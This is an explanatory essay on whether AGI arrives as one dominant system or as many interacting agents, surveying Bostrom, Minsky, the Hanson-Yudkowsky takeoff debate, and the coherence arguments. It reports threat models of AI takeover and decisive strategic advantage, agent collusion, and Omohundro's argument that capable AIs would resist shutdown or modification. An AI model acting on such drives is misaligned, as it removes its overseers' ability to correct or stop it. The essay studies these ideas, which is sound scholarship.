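# One AI or many: how two pictures of artificial general intelligence shaped safety research

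## What is a singleton, and what is a society of AI agents?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do the whole range of mental work that people do. Researchers concerned with its safety have worked from two pictures of how it will arrive. In one, a single AI surpasses every rival. In the other, advanced capability is spread across a large population of AI systems that trade, compete and cooperate. Researchers who expect one dominant AI ask whether its goals are right, while those who expect thousands ask how the AIs will treat one another. If AI ran a country's electricity supply, the first group would worry that the system controlling the grid would cut costs by letting hospitals lose power. The second group would worry that a thousand trading programs, each working for a different power station, would learn to collude to keep prices high.

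An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. How much it must decide for itself is debatable. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) let an agent receive its goal from a user but require it to be the main decision-maker. A trading algorithm that rigidly executes a programmed strategy doesn't qualify, because the firm that wrote the strategy made the decisions.

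A unified optimizer is one AI system that acts as if it maximises a single utility function over the long run. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent prefers the option with the highest expected number. Suppose a delivery robot's function gives 10 to a parcel that arrives on time, 4 to a late one and 0 to a lost one. A shortcut offers a 30% chance of arriving on time and a 70% chance of losing the parcel, so its expected value is 3. The robot therefore takes the slow road, which guarantees a late delivery worth 4. Expected utility theory generalises this way of choosing.

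Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. The robot's function leaves out pedestrians, so a robot that maximised it perfectly could still be badly misaligned.

AGI has no settled definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats it as a family of related concepts and attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differences between them. Some definitions fit one picture better than the other. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It grades one model at a time, using adapted human psychological tests that cover ten domains such as reasoning and memory (GPT-4 scored 27%, GPT-5 57%). A definition based on economic effect is more permissive, since a crowd of narrow systems could satisfy it even if no single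 system came near a passing grade.

### Bostrom's singleton

In set theory, a singleton is a set with one member. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed the word for world politics. He used it in an appendix to *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) and defined it fully in *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006), a short note dated 2005. A singleton in his sense is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers would include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and effectively controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

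Bostrom's examples of a singleton are more varied than the definition suggests. They include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine powerful enough that nobody could thwart its plans. A singleton could also have no ruler. For example, a moral code might require its followers to favour one another. Once enough people had adopted it and could check on one another, holdouts would have a selfish reason to join. If the code were detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the world, the code and its adherents together would be the singleton.

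He adds that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a superintelligent singleton might only enforce a few background conditions that its inhabitants hardly noticed. The term describes who makes the final decisions and leaves open how any AI is built, or whether there is an AI at all.

Later usage gave the term narrower associations. LessWrong's wiki entry *Singleton*, on a forum where much early discussion of AI safety took place, gives as its first example an AGI that has gone through an "intelligence explosion", a burst of self-improvement. It adds that such a singleton might be an unfriendly AI or a friendly one that prevents unfriendly ones. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Pablo explains the idea as humanity behaving roughly like a coherent agent. Neither description is wrong,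 but a reader who sees them together can easily go from "one final authority" to "one machine with one goal", a different and much stronger claim.

Some early writers wanted a singleton as well as expecting one, because of the problems it could prevent. Bostrom lists arms races, a wasteful scramble to colonise space, extreme inequality after a technological breakthrough, and evolution in directions nobody would choose. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) examines the last of these. It considers digital minds that can copy themselves almost instantly. Those that hand over every faculty to more efficient specialist modules would outcompete those that keep hobbies, friendships or perhaps consciousness itself. One country could tax the first kind and subsidise the second, but it would lose ground to neighbours that pursued only output. Only an authority without external competitors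 could maintain the subsidy indefinitely. The singleton therefore entered the discussion partly as a way to prevent the harms of competition among many agents.

The case against a singleton is that if it goes bad, there are no other states to which its people can emigrate, or which can overtake it, intervene or set a better example. Building one by force could start the war it was meant to prevent, and Bostrom warns that an oppressive regime might become global and permanent. He nonetheless judged it "more likely true than not" that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through city-states to international bodies, and to the chance that somebody gains a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology. The trend is weak evidence that a singleton will form, since small units might keep merging into larger ones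 until two or three remain, then stop. Bostrom himself notes that some technologies, including cryptography, work against centralisation.

The alternative to a singleton is a multipolar world, in which several actors or AI systems hold comparable power and none can overrule the rest. In *Multipolar Scenarios*, Arnold and Dakara describe it more simply as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world.

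### Societies inside a mind and between minds

The idea of a society of agents is older than that of the singleton, though it began as a theory of how one mind works. In the prologue to *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky set out to show that one can build a mind from many little parts he called agents, "each mindless by itself".

*Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) traces the theory to problems with a robot that Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The robot looked at structures made of children's blocks and copied them. No single method worked well by itself. The robot could rarely identify a block's shape by vision alone, so it also had to use knowledge of which objects were likely to be there. This went against the conventional view, which Allen Newell had expressed in 1962, that a problem solver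 should be "a single personality, wandering over a goal net". In *Plain Talk About Neurodevelopmental Epistemology*, Minsky (1977) described the mind as an organised society of simple agents that communicate.

Minsky's agents are about the size of a subroutine in a computer program, and Singh warns against thinking of them as a human community, because people are general-purpose and these agents are highly specialised. But Minsky's distinction between an "agent" and an "agency" does apply to the present debate. He called a piece of machinery an agent when seen from outside, as one process, and an agency when seen from inside, as an organisation of parts, so the same machinery can count as one thing or many depending on how it is viewed.

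Today's society of agents consists of whole AI systems, each far more capable than a subroutine. Lee and colleagues propose four conditions that such a population must meet before it deserves the name:

- Each agent has an objective of its own, or its user's, which it can pursue even against the interests of the group. Two agents may both want to maximise profit and still pass.
- The agents live under shared rules, with some way of settling disputes.
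- They are autonomous in the sense described above.
- There are many of them, and they interact over time, so that patterns emerge which no individual explains.

The first condition excludes much of what companies sell as multi-agent AI. In a coding tool, for example, one agent might plan, another write and a third review. They have different jobs but serve one purpose, so Lee and colleagues conclude that the smallest unit that acts independently is the whole team, which is one agent when seen from outside. They say that no population of AI agents yet meets all four conditions.

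Much of the safety debate uses "society of agents" more loosely, to mean any arrangement in which advanced capability is spread across many interacting AI systems with different tasks, owners or goals. One example is K. Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, a 2019 model in which general intelligence belongs to a whole system of task-focused services. Another is "patchwork AGI", the hypothesis that general intelligence first appears in a network of agents, none of which is general alone. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a financial report. A coordinating agent sends one agent to find news and company filings, another to extract the figures and a third to run the analysis in code, then assembles the results. Together they can produce a report that none of them could produce alone. Patchwork AGI would pool skills in this way across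 enough fields to match a human's range. The coordinating agent looks rather like the planner in the coding team, so the looser definition includes groups that Lee and colleagues would count as one actor.

### Three separate questions

People who argue over "one AI or many" are often arguing about different questions. One is whether the AI system is a single agent or an assembly of many parts. Another is whether one actor has final authority or several hold comparable power. The third is whether takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, would be local, inside one project, or global, across the economy. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this third question in 2008.

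An answer to one question does not settle the others.

| Situation | How the AI is built | Who holds power | Where growth happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project's unified optimizer outgrows every rival | one agent | one actor | local |
| One firm runs a million cooperating agents and pulls far ahead | many parts | one actor | local |
| Thieves copy a leading laboratory's system, and rival states each run their own | one agent each | several actors | local |
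| Several countries build rival unified optimizers at about the same pace | one agent each | several actors | global |
| Thousands of firms sell specialised AI services to one another | many parts | several actors | global |
| A world republic governs an economy full of different AIs | many parts | one actor | global |

The situations are not equally likely. Local growth makes it easier for one actor to become dominant, and a project that is far ahead has little reason to share. But these links are only probabilistic, and people who hold strong views on one column often take no position on another. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", according to which the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming strategic superiority. This is a claim about who holds power, and it would fit a winner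 whose AI is a single mind or one whose AI is many specialized systems.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: more scale, a new technical paradigm, large collectives of agents, and AI that improves AI. They stress that these may proceed in parallel. They also estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, work costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Falling prices would give almost everyone access to today's AI abilities, but a laboratory that kept its self-improving systems to itself could still be pulling further ahead in the most advanced AI.

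### How an assumption steers research

Most safety researchers start with a problem rather than by defending a position on all three questions. The problem is usually based on a picture of AGI, and that picture can influence which disaster they fear, what they study, what they count as success and what they leave to others.

Bostrom's 2002 paper describes a disaster for each picture. In one, people tell a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. In the other, competition among minds that copy themselves quickly slowly removes everything people value, and no single system is to blame. Someone who fears the first disaster will want to get one set of goals right before the machine starts. Goals matter less to someone who fears the second, because an agent with good goals may lose the competition.

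What researchers study depends on which danger they fear. Tomašev and colleagues observe that most current alignment methods are designed for a single powerful system. Their examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers steer its training, and chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an overseer reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Surveys of AI risk also focus mainly on individual systems, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). If the danger comes from how systems interact, researchers need to study those interactions. *The AI risk repository* (2024) lists miscoordination among agents that share a goal, conflict among agents that do not, and collusion. It also warns of networks whose members are "individually safe but collectively dangerous", as the electricity traders might be if each passed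 an inspection on its own.

Some single-system methods arose for practical reasons rather than from a belief about the future. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that an "individual" way of thinking shapes how companies build models, how benchmarks rank them and how alignment researchers frame their problem. But they also cite scaling laws, the regularities by which a model improves as its size, data and computing power grow. Those laws gave developers a practical reason to build one bigger model, whatever they expected AGI to look like. Similarly, a researcher who wants to make today's product safer will naturally study that product.

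Success also means something different in each picture. The developer of a single system can measure its abilities, test its alignment, fix any problems and then decide whether to release it. A patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival, so there would be no obvious time to test it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, and for stable, heavily used clusters in the network of contacts between agents. Safety then becomes ongoing work, which they compare to governing a system.

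Researchers seldom state in their papers which problems they leave to others, so these are harder to see. Those who expect one AI to soon be more powerful than every company and government may see market rules and competition law as temporary, and as someone else's subject. Anyone who studies markets of agents may assume that developers have already made each agent do what its owner wants. Tomašev and colleagues don't assume this, and their plan for governing agent markets includes safety requirements for each individual agent, alongside market design, monitoring and regulation.

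## Why did early writers expect one AI project to overtake the rest?

Writers who expected one AI project to leave all the others behind thought AI would differ from other technologies because it could do the work of improving AI. A head start in a new technology usually brings profit rather than world power. The company that makes the best lawnmower this year has to compete again next year, and some of its competitors will have taken its lawnmower apart to learn how it works.

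In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

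Whether an explosion happens depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose the first doubling of a machine's intelligence takes a year, and a machine twice as intelligent does design work twice as fast. If every doubling takes the same amount of work, the tenth takes about 17 hours, and all ten together take less than two years. If each doubling takes four times as much work as the one before, the tenth takes 512 years. Good's argument also leaves open whether the takeoff would be local or global.

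Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over both points in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should already be working out how to make it friendly. Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be emulations, or "ems", which are software copies of particular human brains, while Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an AI directly. They disagreed most about the chance that one such hand-written AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless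 to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Even at 10% the event is unlikely, but someone who believed that figure could reasonably spend a career working on the problem.

### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson asked his readers to imagine themselves as venture capitalists. A company called UberTool has found a set of tools that can improve one another. It plans to spend millions on them, keep the main improvements to itself and use each better tool to improve all the others, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. An investor would want remarkable evidence before believing this plan would work. Hanson asked why a small AI team with the same plan should be more believable.

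The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed in 1962 that computers could become a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. His team built and used such tools, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have ever understood a coming technology so well, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a trip to the future to see modern software would have saved the team. He argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which build up across a large community of makers and users.

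Hanson listed fifteen factors that influence how far ahead the winner gets in a given industry. Lumpy design widens the gap. If a lawnmower's quality depends on one or two crucial choices, the firm that guesses right will be far ahead, whereas the effects of a thousand small choices tend to average out. The gap also widens when earlier wins help a firm win again, or when competitors start with very different resources. Information leaks narrow the gap because rivals copy the best design, and shared standards make the leaks more useful by helping rivals understand what they see. Firms that buy parts from one another share in the winner's gains.

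Hanson thought the gap between leaders and their rivals was narrowing over the course of history. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth, but the inventors of farming and industry did much less to crowd out their rivals. He thought this was mainly because information had come to leak more easily.

Yudkowsky agreed with all the factors and added several. The most important to him was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought Engelbart's tools had too little of it. They made the team somewhat faster, but not enough to speed up the next round of tools, and the human brains that did most of the designing stayed the same.

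### The argument from recursion

In Yudkowsky's account, past improvements came from processes that hardly changed themselves. Natural selection shaped brains for hundreds of millions of years, but the brains did not redesign natural selection. People then built up science and technology without rewiring their own brains. An AI that could rewrite its own program would improve the process that made the improvements, so he thought past growth rates were a poor guide to what would follow.

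Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting interest. A $100 bond that pays 10% a year brings in $300 over thirty years if the owner spends the interest. If the owner buys more bonds with it, the $100 grows to about $1,745. In symbols, y = f(t), where progress depends only on time, becomes dy/dt = f(y), where the rate of progress depends on the progress already made. For the bond, the straight line y = mt becomes dy/dt = my, whose solution is exponential. Technology already seems to grow exponentially while human brains stay the same. Making the same substitution for an exponential gives dy/dt = e^y, whose solution, y = −ln(C − t), becomes infinite when t reaches the constant C. Yudkowsky used the equations to show why he expected a break with past trends. He did not expect a real AI to follow that last curve, and he doubted that mathematics could predict the path at all.

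He thought self-improvement would either die out or run away, like a chain reaction in a pile of uranium. Suppose each improvement leads to k more. If k is 0.5, a hundred improvements lead to fifty more, then twenty-five, and the process stops after about two hundred in all. If k is 1.1, the same hundred lead to about 11,700 in the fiftieth round after the first. Steady, manageable growth would require k to stay very close to 1 while the AI itself kept changing, which he considered unlikely. Self-improvement had already died out in Eurisko, a 1980s program that modified its own rules of thumb and improved for a while before stalling.

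Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence that k could stay high. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and natural selection produced humans from apelike ancestors without visibly slowing down. He argued that if blind selection met no barrier on the way to human intelligence, an intelligent designer should not expect one there either.

Hanson was not persuaded, because evolution's flaws as a designer show that improvements are possible but not how quickly anyone will find them. He also distrusted the equations. Real economies contain dozens of things that speed one another up, and together they usually produce ordinary exponential growth. If a theorist picks two of them and leaves out diminishing returns, the equations will predict explosive growth whether or not it would really happen. Neither man had a measurement of how strong the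 feedback would be, so the equations did little to settle the disagreement.

### Would the improvements stay in one place?

Rapid feedback does not by itself produce a single winner, because a whole industry could go through it together. Hanson called locality "the real sticking point". Yudkowsky sketched what he took to be his opponent's expectation: a large population of specialised AIs that trade knowledge and skills and improve as a group, while their owners and suppliers all profit. (Drexler later worked out his own distributed version of recursive improvement.)

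Yudkowsky thought AIs of different designs would have great difficulty sharing what they had learned. If two AIs see an apple for the first time and each forms its own concept of it, their thoughts are in effect in different languages. He noted that nobody in 2008 bought ready-made knowledge and plugged it into a new AI program, because it was easier to learn everything again from raw examples. He thought changes to an AI's own code would be even harder to pass on, so the benefits would build up in the AI that made them. Even if AIs did learn to trade improvements, he added, human brains could not install them, so people would still be left behind.

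Hanson answered that new technologies nearly always appear in many incompatible styles and then settle on a few standards. Academic researchers like to start afresh, he said, while commercial developers want their products to work together. He also thought that knowledge, or "content", mattered more than architecture. One project would find it hard to overtake the others if AI improved mostly by accumulating content that many firms shared, but it might do so if progress depended on a few architectural insights.

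### Total war

The sharpest exchange was about how belief in a single winner might affect people. Hanson warned that groups can frame any big technology as a total war, in which nobody may share with the other side or tolerate internal dissent. Each group that believes this gives the others reason to believe it too, so the belief makes itself true. He wanted AI firms to seek profits, depend on one another and trust in property rights.

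In "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky replied that whether one party gets the option of taking over depends on the technology, and that careful language cannot remove that option. If progress is smooth, nobody dominates, even without sharing. If progress is steeper, sharing prevents domination, and this is the only case in which fear that one party will dominate can cause it to happen. He placed AI in a third case, where progress is so abrupt that one more discovery might let a party overrule everyone, even if it belonged to a sharing agreement. An unfriendly AI with that much power would take the universe if doing so gave it, say, 1,000 units of value and trade gave it only 10.

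Yudkowsky also feared a singleton less than Hanson did. He thought a world with many powers and no final authority would waste vast resources on defence and could not reliably stop anyone from keeping tortured minds as slaves. Like Bostrom, he thought a good singleton might stay in the background. Hanson remained uneasy because he thought the rest of the world would treat a project's announced plan to build an AI and have it take over as a declaration of war, whatever the project said about its values. Yudkowsky objected that someone writing a computer program had not yet attacked anyone.

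Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than their tone suggests. Hanson restated Yudkowsky's position in his own words, ending with the conclusion that if nobody could prevent other people's attempts to build AI, the only reasonable strategy was to be first with a friendly one. He accepted that this conclusion followed from the premises, and said he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if they held. But he did not accept the premises, especially that an AI's abilities would double within hours, far faster than rivals could react.

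The friendliness of the first AI therefore mattered most to people who thought no others would follow it. Hanson proposed measures for a world with many developers. They could buy shares in one another, so that nobody would mind too much who won, and they could carry insurance against harm done by their AIs, as he thought owners of pit bulls should. Insurers who feared large claims would then insist on tests.

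### What is a six-month lead worth?

Hanson's remark about reaction times suggests a calculation. If two projects' capabilities double at the same rate, the leader is 2^(lead / doubling time) times as capable as its rival. A six-month lead therefore makes the leader about 1.19 times as capable if capability doubles every two years, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

If two projects follow the same steady growth curve, the ratio between them stays at 1.19, so a small lead becomes a large one only if growth speeds up or the leader grows faster than its rival. Yudkowsky's argument from recursion explains how both could happen.

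In the debate, Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean about sixty doublings within a week, or one every 2.8 hours. At that speed, a rival one day behind would be about 380 times weaker. Yudkowsky said sixty doublings was too high for a week, but that even a two-year takeoff would support his argument. He spoke of an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI had advanced nanotechnology. If that improvement were spread evenly over two years, a project six months ahead would be about 3 times as capable as its rival for a hundredfold improvement, and about 32 times as capable for a millionfold one. A project with only a threefold lead might be no more than a very rich company. Hanson pointed out that if such an AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project might keep its secret that long.

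Several things that happen in real industries are missing from the formula:

- **Copying.** A rival that learns how the leader did it can skip much of the work, which shortens the lead.
- **Theft.** Someone who steals the finished model closes nearly the whole gap in a day, if they have the computers to run it.
- **Purchase of inputs.** A leader that buys chips makes the chipmaker richer, and one that sells access to its AI helps its customers, who may include its rivals.

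Some of the omitted factors favour the leader, which could use its temporary advantage to buy up scarce computers or break into a rival's systems. But a project 64 times as good at research wouldn't necessarily have 64 times the power, because armies, factories and legal rights don't double every month.

### Bostrom and the decisive advantage

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these arguments to a much wider audience. It describes how the leading project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. Such a project would not necessarily become a singleton, because it might choose not to use its advantage.

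Bostrom modelled the speed of takeoff as optimisation power, the amount of well-directed effort that goes into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. An AI that contributes to its own design increases optimisation power as it improves. He then compared the possible speeds with the lags between competitors in past technology races, which typically ran from a few months to a few years. The leader would probably finish before anyone else had started if takeoff lasted days or weeks, but several projects would have time to catch up if it lasted decades. For takeoffs of intermediate length, the outcome would depend on the details.

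The atomic bomb gave the United States a large advantage, but not world domination. The United States tested one in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. The United States did not establish a world government in those four years, and it is doubtful that it could have. Human governments are divided, cautious and unsure of their strength, and often content with less than total control. Bostrom argued that an AI with a single set of goals might have none of these reasons to hold back.

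In a separate chapter on multipolar outcomes, Bostrom drew on Hanson's economics of emulated minds, which Hanson had been writing about since 1994. Once someone has emulated one good accountant, copies cost almost nothing to make. If the computer that runs a copy costs $2 an hour, competition will push the pay for accounting towards $2 an hour, for humans as well as emulations. People who own shares or land could live very well, but those with only their labour to sell could not. Bostrom compared these workers to horses, whose numbers in America fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million by the early 1950s, after cars and tractors had taken over their work. He also warned that a multipolar world might not last, since one party could pull ahead in some later transition. Readers therefore encountered Hanson's society of minds as one chapter in a book mostly about how to control a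 single superintelligence.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later argued for a gradual takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces his case to a 2018 essay. Christiano expected world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, to double within four years before it ever doubled within one, because AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it. He still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. If an AI project grew only as quickly as world output, a six-month lead would put it ahead by a factor of 1.09 when output doubled in four years and 1.41 when it doubled in one. A gradual takeoff would also give people time to test weaker systems and influence governments, so Astral Codex Ten concludes that those who expect one should worry less about getting every technical detail right in advance.

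### How the argument looks in 2026

No project has yet overtaken the rest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind. The leaks between projects that Hanson described are a large part of the reason.

The clearest example is distillation, in which developers train one model on the answers of a stronger one. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. In one project from November 2024, two months after OpenAI first released o1, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting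 10,750 examples to train a model made by Alibaba.

This is close to the trade in ready-made knowledge that Yudkowsky thought so difficult. The two models did not need to share an internal language, because the knowledge could pass between them as ordinary text. Borrowing goes the other way too. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models.

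Hanson's record is mixed, however. He told Yudkowsky that an AI would have to inherit big chunks of humanity's accumulated content, which fairly describes a language model trained on most of the written internet. But he also called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence, and today's models were made in a very similar way. The brain emulations he expected have not been built either.

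Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model does, and developers still need computing power, which America is trying to deny China by restricting sales of advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation will depend on other people's breakthroughs. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

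The evidence for concentration comes from inside the laboratories. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

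This is the best evidence so far that the feedback Good described has begun. It is much weaker evidence that one project is pulling ahead of the others, because the estimate compares Anthropic with its own past. If a rival starts six months of progress behind and keeps its old pace while Anthropic goes twice as fast, the gap after a year is eighteen months of progress at the old pace. If both go twice as fast, the gap is still six months. Lorica reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other laboratories' models.

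Other developers have sped up as well. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026), the research group Epoch AI fitted several curves to past results from across the field and checked which best predicted data it had held back. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and credited reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight rival, R1, about four months later. The insight behind these models had a large effect on the whole field, but it gave OpenAI a lead of only months.

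That lead might have lasted longer if OpenAI had kept o1 to itself. Outsiders can distil only a model they can query, and the leading laboratories now have stronger models than the ones they sell. They also guard their methods. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and said it did so to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". UberTool would have guarded its best tools in the same way. Anthropic still sells most of what it makes, which gives competitors something to learn from. A laboratory that used its best models only for its own research would give them much less, and comparisons of public models would not reveal how far ahead it was.

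## Why was advanced AI pictured as a single goal-maximising agent?

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how far one AI project could pull ahead of the others. On the separate question of what the AI itself would be like, many early safety researchers expected an optimizer whose choices would all serve one utility function.

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces this picture to the 2000s, when writers on AI risk took up decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. AI researchers in general were already modelling their systems as rational agents that maximise expected value. This model let people reason about machines nobody had built. For example, someone who knows a chess program's goal can predict that it will win without reading its code or guessing its moves.

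### Expected utility and the money pump

Decision theorists call an option with uncertain results a lottery. If lottery L leads to outcomes o₁ to oₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁U(o₁) + p₂U(o₂) + … + pₙU(oₙ)

The delivery robot used this formula to choose the slow road, and it had a utility function because somebody gave it one. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can act as if it had a utility function even if nobody ever wrote one down. Its preferences only have to meet four conditions:

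- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence.** If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C. The same holds for any other odds.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, a gamble between A and C beats B when the chance of A is high enough, and loses to B when it is low enough.

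An agent that breaks any of these conditions does not maximise expected utility, and it may also lose money to what philosophers call a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers a boat to a car, a piano to a boat, and a car to a piano, and will pay a dollar for any swap it likes. It starts with a car and $100. A trader sells it the boat for the car and a dollar, then the piano for the boat and a dollar, then the car for the piano and a dollar. The agent now has its original car and $97. After 33 rounds it has the car and $1.

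The AI researcher Steve Omohundro turned such losses into a prediction about machines. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) he argued that a system without a utility function has "vulnerabilities" that cost it resources for no benefit. An AI able to improve itself would have a reason to remove them. The argument that grew out of his work and Yudkowsky's makes three claims:

1. A sufficiently capable AI will not keep preferences that make it lose things it values for nothing.
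2. An AI without such weaknesses acts as if it maximised a utility function.
3. Most utility functions give an AI reasons to gather resources and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off or change it.

If all three are true, an AI could be dangerous even though nobody gave it a hostile goal.

### Would a capable AI repair its preferences?

An agent with circular preferences loses money to a money pump only if a trader exploits them, and it could notice after the first round of trades that it was going in circles and stop. Fixing its preferences would also take effort, and an AI might achieve more by getting on with its work. Burden et al. add that humans are the most generally intelligent species we know of and do not obviously maximise anything. Human-level intelligence therefore does not require a utility function, though superintelligence might.

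Defenders can reply that inconsistency costs people money, and that casinos profit from it. An AI that managed investments would face many traders looking for its mistakes. The argument could also matter for an AI that was not perfectly consistent. If an AI were consistent about everything except one trivial choice that never came up, it would strictly have no utility function, but its owners would find it hard to distinguish from an AI that had one.

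### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems*, EJT raised a more technical objection to the claim that an AI without weaknesses must have a utility function. EJT examined the theorems that safety researchers usually cite and found no theorem stating that every agent without a utility function will lose out in some situation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not concern losses. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

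Completeness is the weak point. Suppose you can have either a Fabergé egg or your long-lost wedding album, and you don't prefer one to the other. If you were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you choose it. For most people it wouldn't, so their preferences have a gap that a utility function doesn't allow, because it must score one option higher or both the same.

Gaps in an agent's preferences look exploitable. An agent might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, since it has no preference against doing so, and then swap the album for the egg alone, leaving it a dollar poorer. EJT proposes a rule that the agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg with the dollar, the agent refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. The rule never makes it act against its preferences, because it did not prefer the egg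 to the album. However, EJT's proof assumes that the agent knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a related objection, that utility functions don't account for the possibility that some human values share no common scale. It also disputes that expected utility is the right standard for people or AI.

One reader replied to EJT that completeness seemed quite reasonable, and asked for a concrete example of a powerful, economically useful AI with gaps in its preferences. EJT is still right about the theorems, but the essay shows only that such an AI is possible. The gaps would not make an AI harmless either, because an agent that cannot choose between an egg and an album may still prefer more money to less.

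### Everything maximises something

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function. His example was a robot that only twitches. If a utility function assigns 1 to every possible history of the world in which the robot twitches at every moment, and 0 to every other history, the robot maximises it perfectly. The same construction works for an agent that keeps going around the money pump, since the agent might enjoy trading.

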